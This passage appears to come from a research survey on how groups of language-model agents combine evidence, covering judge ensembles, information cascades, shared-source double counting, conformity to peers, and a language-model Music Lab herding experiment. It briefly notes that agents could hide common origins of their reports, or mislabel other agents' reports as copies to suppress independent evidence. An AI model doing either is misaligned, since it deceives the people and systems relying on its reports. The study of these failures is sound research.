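Mixing models usually reduces the correlation between errors, but the added models may be weaker. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier judges, the effective sample size rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench, a standard test of judges, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety questions where the frontier judges had little individual advantage, the mixed group did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

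A majority vote can get worse even though the evidence improves, because it weights all judges equally. If errors were independent, Bayes' rule would give a judge with 92% accuracy about 3.7 times the weight of one with 66%. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) tested weighting on seven models with accuracies from 63% to 95%. The most popular answer was right 88.6% of the time. Weighting the models by their past reliability raised this to 96.2%, slightly above the best single model's 95.3%. In Kohli's experiment, where the judges' accuracies were all between 64% and 72%, weighting added only 0.2 percentage points.

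Some studies also count how often at least one model is right. For Nee and colleagues' seven models, the figure was 99.8%. Such figures can overstate how much a better voting rule could recover, because seven random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 87% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap between this count and the majority vote. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

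Letting mixed models talk to one another doesn't reliably improve on a vote. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, formed 80 teams of three small open models from different families. After debate, teams of strong models were right 93.7% of the time and teams of weak ones 75.6%. Other combinations fell in between, as their members' strength would predict. A vote over nine independent answers from the same three models beat the debate by one percentage point. Mixing did help teams correct early mistakes, though. Mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams made up of copies of one model.

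Other debate experiments give conflicting results for teams that mix different models. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed teams scored between the worst and best single-model teams. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that mixed teams did worse than the better of the two single-model teams in six of eight comparisons. In one, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 33.7%. But another mixture reached 62.0% on the same task, although its two models scored only 39.3% and 20.7% in single-model teams. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that a mixture beat the best single model on formal logic with the same number of agents. *PACE* (2026) re-examines an earlier experiment that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B, and finds that the mixture beat the stronger model in three debate formats but not in a fourth. An operator therefore has to compare a mixed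 team with its best member on the task in question.

A mixed group also gains nothing if its members ignore one another. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had small open models play a game in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same made-up word. When agents could remember past meetings, groups of copies of the model Yi agreed by the end of 17 of 18 runs. In a mixed group, Yi agents saw a different word from another model family about a thousand times under each pairing rule and adopted it in 1.5–3.0% of cases. The other models adopted Yi's words in 0.4–5.7% of cases. The game shows that agents can see another model's output many times and be almost uninfluenced by it. It can't show whether they would have rejected real evidence, because no word was correct.

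### Evidence that can overturn a consensus

The other half of the premise is about how strong a signal can be. Acemoglu and colleagues call the choice between bounded and unbounded beliefs partly a matter of interpretation and partly an empirical question. For AI agents, which assumption fits depends on where the signal comes from.

A model's stated confidence is usually weak evidence. The agents in Begin and colleagues' markets reported confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 but were right only about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, a report of 0.95 favours the agent's answer by 2.3 to one instead of 19 to one. A single log file is only slightly weaker evidence, at 1.86 to one.

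A test can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a correct program always passes and a faulty one passes with probability q. A pass then favours "correct" by a factor of 1/q. If q is 0.01, one pass outweighs a lead of seven log files. A failure is conclusive, because no correct program fails. In one of Li and Hai's tasks, models approved or rejected 357 programs, 157 of which contained a change that made them fail an official test. Running the tests would have identified all 157, however many models had approved them.

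The value of a test depends on which model wrote it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model writes, defends and tests a program, it tends to leave the same flaws in all three stages. For those flaws, q may be close to 1, and more tests from the same model add little.

A formal proof avoids much of this problem because a separate program, which doesn't share the model's blind spots, checks every step. The main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the original question. A retrieved record can also be decisive if it is reliable and concerns the right case. For example, a trustworthy server record showing that the outage began before the update would settle the investigators' question, even if all nine log files suggested that the update caused the outage.

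Strictly speaking, any check with a fixed error rate gives bounded evidence. But the consensus of a finite group is also bounded. Agents' signals are in effect unbounded if three conditions hold:

- The strongest signals outweigh the strongest consensus that the group can reach.
- Such signals can support either answer. A test that can only expose faults may rescue a group that wrongly approves a program, but not one that wrongly rejects it.
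- Agents keep obtaining these signals, including after a consensus has formed.

Agents are most likely to bring independent and decisive evidence when they work on code, mathematics or questions that reliable records can settle. They can rarely check forecasts or matters of judgment in time, so the results for bounded beliefs are the better guide for those tasks.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

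An agent may have decisive evidence but share only its answer. Suppose a cascade of yes answers has begun in the outage example, and 5% of later agents can run a test that is right with probability 0.99. An agent whose test contradicts the cascade answers no. As with the isolated agents in Theorem 4, Bayesian readers give this no the full weight of the test, 99 to one, even though they see only the answer. A reader that only counts answers would dismiss it because the yes answers outnumber it.

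If the test confirms the cascade's answer of yes, even Bayesian readers miss the result, because the agent's yes looks like any other and favours that answer by only 1.05 to one. If the agent attached the test result, its yes would favour that answer by 99 to one.

Li and Hai show that if models share more errors on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a slightly divided vote. Their limit on accuracy applies only when the group must decide from votes alone, so agents can avoid it by passing on evidence that isn't affected by the models' shared errors. Nee and colleagues recommend that agents name the exact evidence behind any change of answer, because a retrieved source, a calculation or a tool run adds information that repeated disagreement doesn't. A reader who doubts a test result can also rerun the test.

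## Whether language models recognise reports that share a source

An agent that attaches evidence to its answer helps the group only if readers can tell whether that evidence is new. Suppose three agents each report yes, and each report is right with probability 0.65. The probability of yes should be 0.86 if the reports rest on three different log files, but only 0.65 if all three agents read the same file. Theorem 2 assumes that agents can handle such cases correctly, because they know whom they see and what those agents are likely to have seen.

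Language models mishandle reports that share a source in several ways. A model may have no record of where reports came from, or it may ignore the record it has. It may also discount related reports so heavily that it discards real evidence. Source labels help a model that lacks such a record but not one that ignores it, and they can make an overcautious model perform worse.

### What the text of a report can't reveal

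In computer security, a Sybil attack is when one participant creates many fake identities. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) applies the idea to evidence, calling a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the truth beyond what earlier reports contain. Formally, I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the truth, Z is the new report and R is the earlier reports. An honest summary can be an epistemic Sybil even if it repeats none of the earlier wording.

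Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can always tell a Sybil from real corroboration. Two reports of yes, each right with probability 0.65, justify a probability of 0.65 if one is a copy of the other and 0.78 if they are independent, so any single answer is wrong in at least one case. With three reports the gap is wider, and the best compromise, 0.76, is off by 0.11 in both cases.

A reader who knows how common copying is will do better on average. If copying and independence are equally likely at the outset, three matching reports suggest copying, because copies always match, while three independent reports all match only 32% of the time. The reader should then answer 0.70, which is still too high if the reports are copies and far too low if they are independent.

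Sending one source through many agents can't create information that the source lacked, but it isn't always useless, since one agent may catch what another misreads. The document's own error is common to every report, so the earlier ceiling on effective sample size limits the gain. If that error has variance σ², and the agents' reading errors have variance ν² and correlation γ, an unlimited number of reports is worth

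(σ² + ν²) / (σ² + γν²)

single ones.

Bara estimated these quantities by having a small Claude model read memos about fictional companies and work out their quarterly revenue. If reading errors were independent, an unlimited number of readers of one memo would be worth about three single reports. The measured correlation between reading errors was 0.72, which lowers that ceiling to about 1.2.

Pooling that ignores shared sources becomes badly overconfident. In simulations, Bara compared naive pooling, which treats all reports as independent, with provenance-aware pooling, which accounts for which reports share a source. Each method gave a range that should contain the truth 95% of the time. As the number of reports drawn from one source rose from 1 to 32, the naive range went from containing the truth 95% of the time to 38%, while the provenance-aware range stayed at about 95%.

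With reports from the real model on 300 fictional companies, the success rate of naive pooling fell from 94% to 26%. The provenance-aware rate stayed between 85% and 94%, and a version that also allowed for correlated reading errors reached 94–95%. When 16 reports came from 16 separate memos, naive and provenance-aware pooling both succeeded 93% of the time. Naive pooling therefore works with many reports as long as each comes from a separate source.

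Software that groups reports by similar wording is a poor substitute for a record of their origins. Bara tested one such method on sets of four reports. Rewording the explanations changed the estimated number of sources by 1.4 on average, whereas changing the true number from one to four changed the estimate by only 0.04. The test was deliberately hard because the explanations came from templates that contained no information about the source.

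Real text sometimes carries traces of a shared source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 news articles for shared wording and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The software they used recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded.

A second test looked for names and figures that the earlier article lacked. It caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, a small open model, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the separate articles that journalists had based on the same agency story or press release, because the journalists had added details of their own. The test could similarly miss a report by an agent that summarises a colleague's report and adds a finding.

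### Six reports from two sources

Even a reader that knows which reports share a source must decide how much to discount them. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which the right discount has an exact value. A program picks a hidden yes-or-no answer and generates two sources, each right with probability a. Each source issues three reports, and each report independently reverses the source's answer with probability e.

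Shao and colleagues chose a and e so that every report is right with probability 0.65, however dependent the reports are. They measured dependence as the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source, and set it to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0, the source always knows the truth and errors enter each report independently, so the reports are as good as three separate log files. At 1, the source is right with probability 0.65 and every report copies it.

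Each case gave the models six reports, the starting probability, the values of a and e, and the source of each report. This is enough to calculate the correct probability exactly. The test has 2,976 cases, or "worlds", with 744 at each level of dependence.

The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and what probability they justify if yes and no start out equally likely. The last two columns give the average squared error from the correct probability. The count-once rule keeps only the earliest report from each source.

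| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability they justify | Error of the count-once rule | Error of Claude Haiku 5.5, unaided |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.031 |

At a dependence of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth as much. If a source's reports split two to one, they count as exactly one report for the majority side at every level of dependence below 1.

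Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the correct probability in 2,974 and 2,975 of the 2,976 worlds, respectively. Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Both models followed this rule in every world, including those where it gave the wrong answer. When the reports were independent, their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

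When reports are independent, the rule of counting only each source's first report can make a model underconfident. If all six reports say yes, the correct probability of yes is 0.98, but the rule gives 0.78. The rule can also reverse the answer. If each source's first report says no and its other two say yes, four of the six reports favour yes and the correct probability is 0.78, but the rule keeps only the two that say no and gives 0.22. Following the majority within each source instead would cut the expected error for independent reports from 0.045 to 0.019.

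The same instruction helped models that had made larger mistakes. Haiku gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level, and on average treated three exact copies as 2.9 independent reports. The instruction brought its error close to that of the rule, so it became less accurate when dependence was low and more accurate when dependence was high. GPT-6 Luna repeated the starting probability in about half of its answers, as if there were no reports. The instruction made it somewhat more accurate on independent reports, but it hardly ever gave the answer the rule required unless that answer was the starting probability.

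A milder note worked better for the strong models. It said that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid over-counting and under-counting. Across the four models and four levels of dependence, the largest average loss from this note was 0.0002.

These results show that some current models can do the Bayesian calculation once they are told that the reports are dependent. In a further test, Opus and Sol also distinguished new evidence from new wording. They changed their answers by exactly the right amount after a new report, and gave almost identical answers whether a repeated report was a copy or a paraphrase.

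But much of the models' accuracy came from being told exactly how dependent the sources were. When Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers describing dependence with one of four verbal levels, Opus came within 0.001 of the correct answer in only 319 of 998 worlds, and Sol in 435. Exact answers weren't to be expected without the exact numbers, and the weights the models gave to sources remained reasonable. When dependence was 0.3, for instance, Opus valued an agreeing source at 1.86 reports instead of 1.70.

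Reasoning before answering may also matter. Opus and Sol ran with reasoning turned on, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off. When a later version of the prompt told Haiku not to show its reasoning, the number of nearly exact answers it gave fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. A team that asks its agents for quick verdicts may therefore lose the ability this experiment demonstrates.

### Lineage that models see but don't use

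In ordinary documents, no prompt states how strongly two reports depend on each other, so the reader must notice that they share an origin and realise that this matters. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this with publications from clinical trials. One trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of the same patients.

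For each of three treatments, GPT-5.5 was given the main report of a trial and two other papers, one from the same trial and one from a different trial. It picked out the independent trial in all ten attempts per treatment. In separate calls, it assessed the main report together with the later paper from the same trial, and marked that paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts per treatment. It recognised exact repeats, so it failed only when shared evidence appeared in a new publication.

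On two further treatments, Krishna and colleagues showed the trial identifiers and told the models to combine evidence by trial. For both, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five to zero, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, continued to make the error every time. Qwen did so even in a test where it was told outright that the papers came from one trial. The evidence covers only five treatments, since repeating a question provides little evidence about other questions. The error is calling a later paper on the same trial independent; using that paper is still reasonable because it can add useful detail.

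Metales and colleagues found the same contrast between models in tests with news reports. They invented false claims about fictional people, so the models had no prior knowledge of them, and asked whether each was true. Some prompts contained one report. Others contained three identical reports from different outlets, with or without a note that all were reprints of one wire story. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

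| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The two smallest models treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to them. They weren't simply counting copies, since both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Llama accepted none when all three copies came from one outlet, so it seems to have responded to the number of outlet names, which syndication increases.

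*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured how much a model's choice between two conflicting answers depends on whether two messages come from the same observation or separate ones. Only this varied, while the number of messages and messengers stayed fixed. Separate observations shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 59 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. In other scenarios, where the quality of the evidence and the sources' track records also varied, the effect on GPT-6 Sol was less than one point. A model that is sensitive to shared sources in one setting may therefore not be in another. These scenarios have no single correct answer, so the shifts don't measure accuracy.

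The way a prompt presents lineage changes how much lineage affects a model. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the facts about each source in a structured record, lineage had an effect of 36 points. Adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 58 points. An operator whose agents ignore lineage can therefore try explaining how to use it before replacing the model.

### When models discount too much

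Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted to the note about reprints in the opposite way from the small models. It accepted 64% of false claims after one report but none after three copies with the note. Three copies contain at least as much evidence as one, so the note should not have lowered acceptance below 64%. With the same note, the model also rejected every true claim about invented people.

Forcing the model to choose between true and false exaggerates this reaction. When it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims after a single report. It had little confidence in either case, and the note changed its forced answers from true to false.

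Labels can also mislead a model that relies on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when three reports differed in wording, but only 36% when Metales and colleagues labelled the same reports as rewrites of one story. An agent that can attach such labels to other agents' reports can use them to suppress independent evidence.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured the effect of both kinds of labelling error in four small open models. They changed only how the prompt divided the same words into records. Splitting one source into four records raised its influence on the answer by 10–33 percentage points, and merging four sources into one record lowered theirs by 9–32 points. Software that merges every suspected copy therefore stops copies from gaining extra influence, but reduces the influence of independent sources merged by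 mistake by a similar amount.

Removing detected copies before the model reads them avoids relying on the model to discount them. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulated news stream in which a model decided which claims to learn. Across the four models tested in this role, showing only one report from each group of copies cut acceptance of copied lies by 10–24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points.

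Counting the groups instead of judging the evidence worked much worse. The software missed 8% of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies of a lie, it had a 57% chance of missing at least one. A rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources accepted the lie whenever the software missed a copy, so a dishonest source could succeed just by sending more copies.

### Training models to respect lineage

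Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to estimate probabilities from sets of reports. Each prompt states which reports repeat earlier ones and which contain a new observation. Ordinary training teaches a model the correct probability for each prompt separately. The new method also compares related prompts. It penalises the model if adding only repeats changes its answer, or if its response to a new observation depends on how many repeats came before.

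After eight repeats of old evidence, models with ordinary training had drifted by 1.0–1.1 in log-odds, enough to turn a probability of 0.65 into about 0.84. The new method cut this drift by 89–91%. It also cut error on new observations by 41–44%, so the models had not simply learned to ignore everything they read.

Huang and colleagues ran a stricter check using pairs of reports with the same author and content, changing only whether the prompt called the report a repeat or a new observation. Models with ordinary training distinguished the two by only 3–7% of the correct amount, compared with 77–78% for those trained with the new method.

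The benefit carried over to a simulated feedback loop, in which a model's confidence determined how many people repeated its answer back to it. Errors fell by 65–91%, depending on the model and the measure. All the examples are synthetic questions with two answers, and the training doesn't teach models to discover lineage that nobody has recorded.

### Relays and labels in an observation graph

When several agents relay one hub's report, they can appear to agree independently. Suppose a hub reads one log file and reports yes, and seven agents with no evidence of their own pass this on to a lead agent. If the lead treats the seven messages as independent, it puts the probability of yes at 0.99 instead of 0.65. Agents with persuasion bias make this error because they ignore repetition. Careful agents can make it too when the messages no longer name the hub.

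The right correction depends on what the intermediate agents add. Suppose now that the hub, the seven agents and the lead each have their own log file. Each of the seven sees the hub's file, combines it with its own and sends the lead a probability. The lead doesn't see the hub.

| How the lead treats the seven reports | What it uses | Probability that it is right |
| :- | :- | :- |
| As independent | The hub's file seven times, the other eight files once | 0.66 |
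| As one, because they share the hub | Three files | 0.72 |
| By the files that each report rests on | All nine files once | 0.83 |

If the lead treats the reports as independent, it follows the hub unless all eight other files disagree. Counting the reports as one removes the repetition but also discards six of the agents' own files. The lead can use all the evidence only if a label lists the underlying files and what each one showed. With a label that names just the hub, the lead would know that the reports overlap but not by how much.

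Liu, Zhou and Wang add that whether two reports share a source can depend on the question. Two articles may take one measurement from the same source but contain separate evidence on another point. Labels therefore belong on individual claims rather than whole messages.

These labels must also survive each summary on the way to the lead. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unverified claims through chains of five small models, each summarising for the next. When the models passed on only text, 63% of the final versions kept the original meaning if one model filled all five places, compared with 31% in a chain of five different models. Cao and Dou tried only one order of the different models, so a single poor summariser may explain much of the difference.

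Cao and Dou then had each agent receive and return a structured record of the claim's source, evidence and history. In the chains that used one model throughout, about 97% of the final versions kept the original meaning. At each step, agents returned the full record correctly 84–94% of the time. If these failures were independent and nothing repaired a damaged record, only about 60% of records would still be intact after all five steps. Software can avoid this loss by carrying the record alongside the text, so that no model has to copy it.

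*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes such a record for every claim. The idea comes from the study of hadith (reports about the words and deeds of Muhammad), in which scholars trace the chain of people who passed on each report. In an AI system, the chain names every source, program, model and person that produced or changed the claim. If any step is missing, the claim gets a weak grade however reliable the recorded steps are. A hub that drops its sources from a summary therefore lowers the grade of everything that other agents derive from it.

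Even a complete record can't prove that reports are independent. Bara points out that two data sets with different labels may share a cause that nobody recorded, and that agents have a reason to hide common origins if independent reports carry more weight. Models offer little protection against this, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes how much weight they give a message even when nothing in the conversation verifies the claim. A source label is therefore more trustworthy when it is written by the software that delivered the evidence than by the agent reporting it.

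## How language models weigh their own evidence against the group's

An agent that knows where a report came from must still decide how far to trust it over its own evidence. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule adds their log-odds. An agent that weights them differently ends up with

log-odds = a × (own evidence) + b × (the group's evidence),

where a Bayesian agent has a = b = 1. Measured weights for language models are often far from 1, and they change with the strength of the evidence and with whether it contradicts what the model already believes.

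### Advice that agrees and advice that doesn't

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, by asking it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers recorded the probability Gemma gave its choice, then told it another model's answer and how often that model was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. They invented the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. In half the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

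With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by an average of 2.58 times the Bayesian amount, compared with 1.10 times for supporting advice. Suppose the model is 80% sure and hears from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90%, and a ratio of 1.10 would raise it to 91%. If the adviser disagrees, confidence should fall to 63%, so the model should keep its answer, but a ratio of 2.58 would lower it to 37%. These ratios compare changes in probability, so they aren't estimates of the weight b.

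Gemma's choices show the same bias. A Bayesian agent drops its answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the agent's own confidence. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, Gemma was equally likely to keep or switch its answer at a confidence of 0.96. When the adviser was right half the time, no better than chance, Gemma was still equally likely to do either at a confidence of 0.77.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight. Newer models can do better, at least when the prompt states how reliable all the evidence is. In the test by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined six reports almost perfectly, but they had no earlier answer to keep or abandon.

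### Cascade tasks in medicine, law and investment

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) estimates how much weight models give their own evidence and the group's in tasks that closely follow the cascade model. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each received one private clue and the choices of one to three advisers, each as reliable as the clue.

| Task | Reliability of each signal | Weight on own clue | Weight on an adviser | Followed own clue when the evidence was balanced |
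| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Law | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medicine | 0.667 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

It made no difference whether the prompt described the advisers as people or as AI systems.

The models distinguished too little between weak and strong evidence. An adviser's choice should have moved the log-odds by 0.20 in the legal task and 0.85 in the investment task, about four times as much. The fitted weights imply that it moved them by 0.31 and 0.60, only about twice as much. But each task used a single level of reliability, so differences in the tasks' wording could account for part of this result.

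If agents pass on only their choices, the ratio a/b matters more than either weight alone. In the medical task both weights are too low but nearly equal, so a model would usually make the Bayesian choice, but with too little confidence. In the legal task the ratio is about one half, so one adviser outweighs the model's own equally good clue.

People tend to err in the other direction. In experiments where people chose in sequence, they followed their own information more often than was best for them, according to a 2010 review by Weizsäcker that Agranov and colleagues cite.

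### Evidence that moves models too little

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, 2025) tested language models of up to 14 billion parameters that had not been trained to act as assistants. They measured the probability a model assigned to each of two options, such as two favourite authors, before and after it was given a piece of evidence. They also measured the probability it assigned to the evidence under each option, which determines how far its beliefs should move.

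Every model updated less than Bayes' rule requires. Across the ten models for which Imran and colleagues list figures, the log-odds moved by 30–48% of the required amount. At 48%, evidence that should raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.80 raises it only to 0.66. Larger models generally followed Bayes' rule more closely. The test involves no other agents, so it concerns how models use evidence in general.

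Belief updating can also weaken during a long task. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against opponents whose type, cards or role they had to infer. The researchers trained simple statistical models to estimate these inferences from the language models' internal states, and compared each change in them with the change Bayes' rule would give.

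In repeated two-action games, Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs at first moved by about the right amount after each new observation, but later moved too little. By round 10, the correlation between actual and Bayesian updates had fallen below half its initial value. In a poker game and a word game, it fell that far by the third turn. The models' internal states also recorded the opponent's first and latest actions more clearly than those in between. An agent may therefore give a colleague's new evidence less weight late in a long discussion than at the start.

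### How both errors can occur

Part of the explanation is that models react to disagreement itself, not only to how informative it is. They overreact when the opposing evidence is weak, as Gemma did with the coin-toss adviser, and can underreact when it is strong.

The order in which an agent sees evidence may also matter. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) gave one model, EXAONE Deep 32B, a prior belief and then a private signal. The model reacted too little to signals that agreed with the prior and too much to signals that contradicted it. In a cascade, an agent's prior comes from the group, so this bias favours the agent's own evidence when the two conflict. The researchers conclude that such agents need a stronger public belief before they ignore their own signals.

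Gemma, by contrast, formed its own view first, and another agent then contradicted it. In both experiments the model gave too much weight to later information that contradicted an existing belief. If this holds more widely, an agent that forms a view before reading the group will defer too much, and one that reads the group first will defer too little. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so neither tests this directly.

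### How overreaction moves the cascade threshold

The log files show what each error does to a group. An agent whose file contradicts the group ignores that file if the group's log-odds exceed

(a/b) × ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 × (a/b).

For a Bayesian agent this corresponds to a public belief of 0.65, and a cascade starts at a lead of two, as before.

If agents give the group's evidence double weight whenever it contradicts their file, but otherwise reason correctly, the threshold falls to a public belief of 0.58, and a single answer is enough to push public belief past it. The second agent then copies the first whatever its own file contains, and so does everyone after it. If agents instead give their own file double weight when it contradicts the group, the threshold rises to 0.78 and a cascade needs a lead of three answers.

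| What agents double | Public belief above which they ignore their file | Lead that starts a cascade | Accuracy of the third agent | Accuracy of the ninth | Accuracy of late agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The opposing group | 0.58 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Nothing (Bayesian) | 0.65 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The opposing file | 0.78 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

If agents give the group even slightly too much weight, the cascade starts at the first answer and the evidence in every later agent's file goes unused. This is because a Bayesian second agent whose file contradicts the first answer is exactly undecided, so any extra weight on the group makes it copy that answer. Agents that overweight their own files delay the cascade only if they count them at least double. The third agent is then less accurate, but its answer reveals new evidence that helps later agents.

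### When every peer disagrees

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured conformity in 23 open models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model answered questions alone, then answered them again with scripted answers from other models. The scripted answers were unanimously wrong if the model had been right and unanimously right if it had been wrong.

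| Questions | Switched from a right answer to one peer's wrong answer | Switched from a right answer to four peers' wrong answer | Switched from a wrong answer to the peers' right answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11% | 23% | 60% |
| Difficult science (GPQA) | 37% | 55% | 70% |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 43% | 71% | 94% |

High conformity can be reasonable. On SimpleQA the models were right only 9% of the time alone, so a Bayesian agent would usually defer to four peers who agreed, unless it had reason to think they were just as ignorant or were copies of one another. The prompts didn't say how reliable the peers were, so these rates can't show how far the models departed from Bayes' rule.

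More accurate models conformed less on both multiple-choice tests, while model size made no clear difference. Models followed peers less often when the peers claimed to be certain than when they only stated their answer. Adding a one-line reason made peers slightly more persuasive on general knowledge, even though the answer it supported was wrong.

### The language-model Music Lab

In 2006 the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, early downloads led to more downloads, and different songs became the most popular in parallel copies of the same market. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment for 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

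The researchers generated 48 new songs and presented only their titles and lyrics. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and recommended any number of the four songs. Agents acted one after another, and every agent in a population ran on the same model.

For each model, 1,440 agents chose in an "independent world" without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Another 5,760 chose in eight separate "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents, where they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. The last 5,760 chose in eight "strong influence" worlds, where the songs also appeared in order of popularity. That makes 168,480 agents across the 13 models.

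This is the closest large test of a full-history graph, but the agents saw only running totals, whereas Theorem 2 assumes they know who saw whom. A running total doesn't show which recommendations were made independently and which were imitations.

Taste also has no correct answer. Hashemi and colleagues therefore compared each song's share of the recommendations in an influence world, p(i), with its share in the independent world, q(i). Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

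D = Σ p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)],

which is zero if the shares are identical. They slightly smoothed the shares so that a song with no recommendations didn't make D infinite. A large divergence means that the agents chose differently from agents who saw no counts, not that they chose worse. It doesn't by itself show that they weighted evidence incorrectly either, since Bayesian agents can also follow a crowd.

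All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both weak and strong influence. Their average divergence was about nine times that of the human participants under weak influence and four times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model tested, diverged more than eight times as much.

With counts, parallel worlds also favoured different songs, whereas two random halves of a model's independent world, which had no counts, recommended songs in almost the same proportions. Under weak influence, the differences between parallel worlds were larger for every model than for people. Under strong influence, they were slightly smaller for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for people.

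### The first 30 agents

The first 30 agents' recommendations in each world strongly predicted those of the other 690. The table compares how closely songs' shares in the influence worlds correlate with their shares in the independent world, and how closely their shares among the first 30 agents correlate with their shares among all later ones.

| Population | With independent choices, weak influence | With the first 30, weak influence | With independent choices, strong influence | With the first 30, strong influence |
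| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

Agents on the same model would choose similar songs anyway, so a high correlation between later choices and those of the first 30 agents doesn't prove imitation. The gap between that correlation and the one with the model's independent choices is better evidence. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the early choices predicted the later ones almost perfectly, while the model's independent choices barely predicted them. The first 30 agents act together as a hub because their recommendations remain in the totals that all later agents see.

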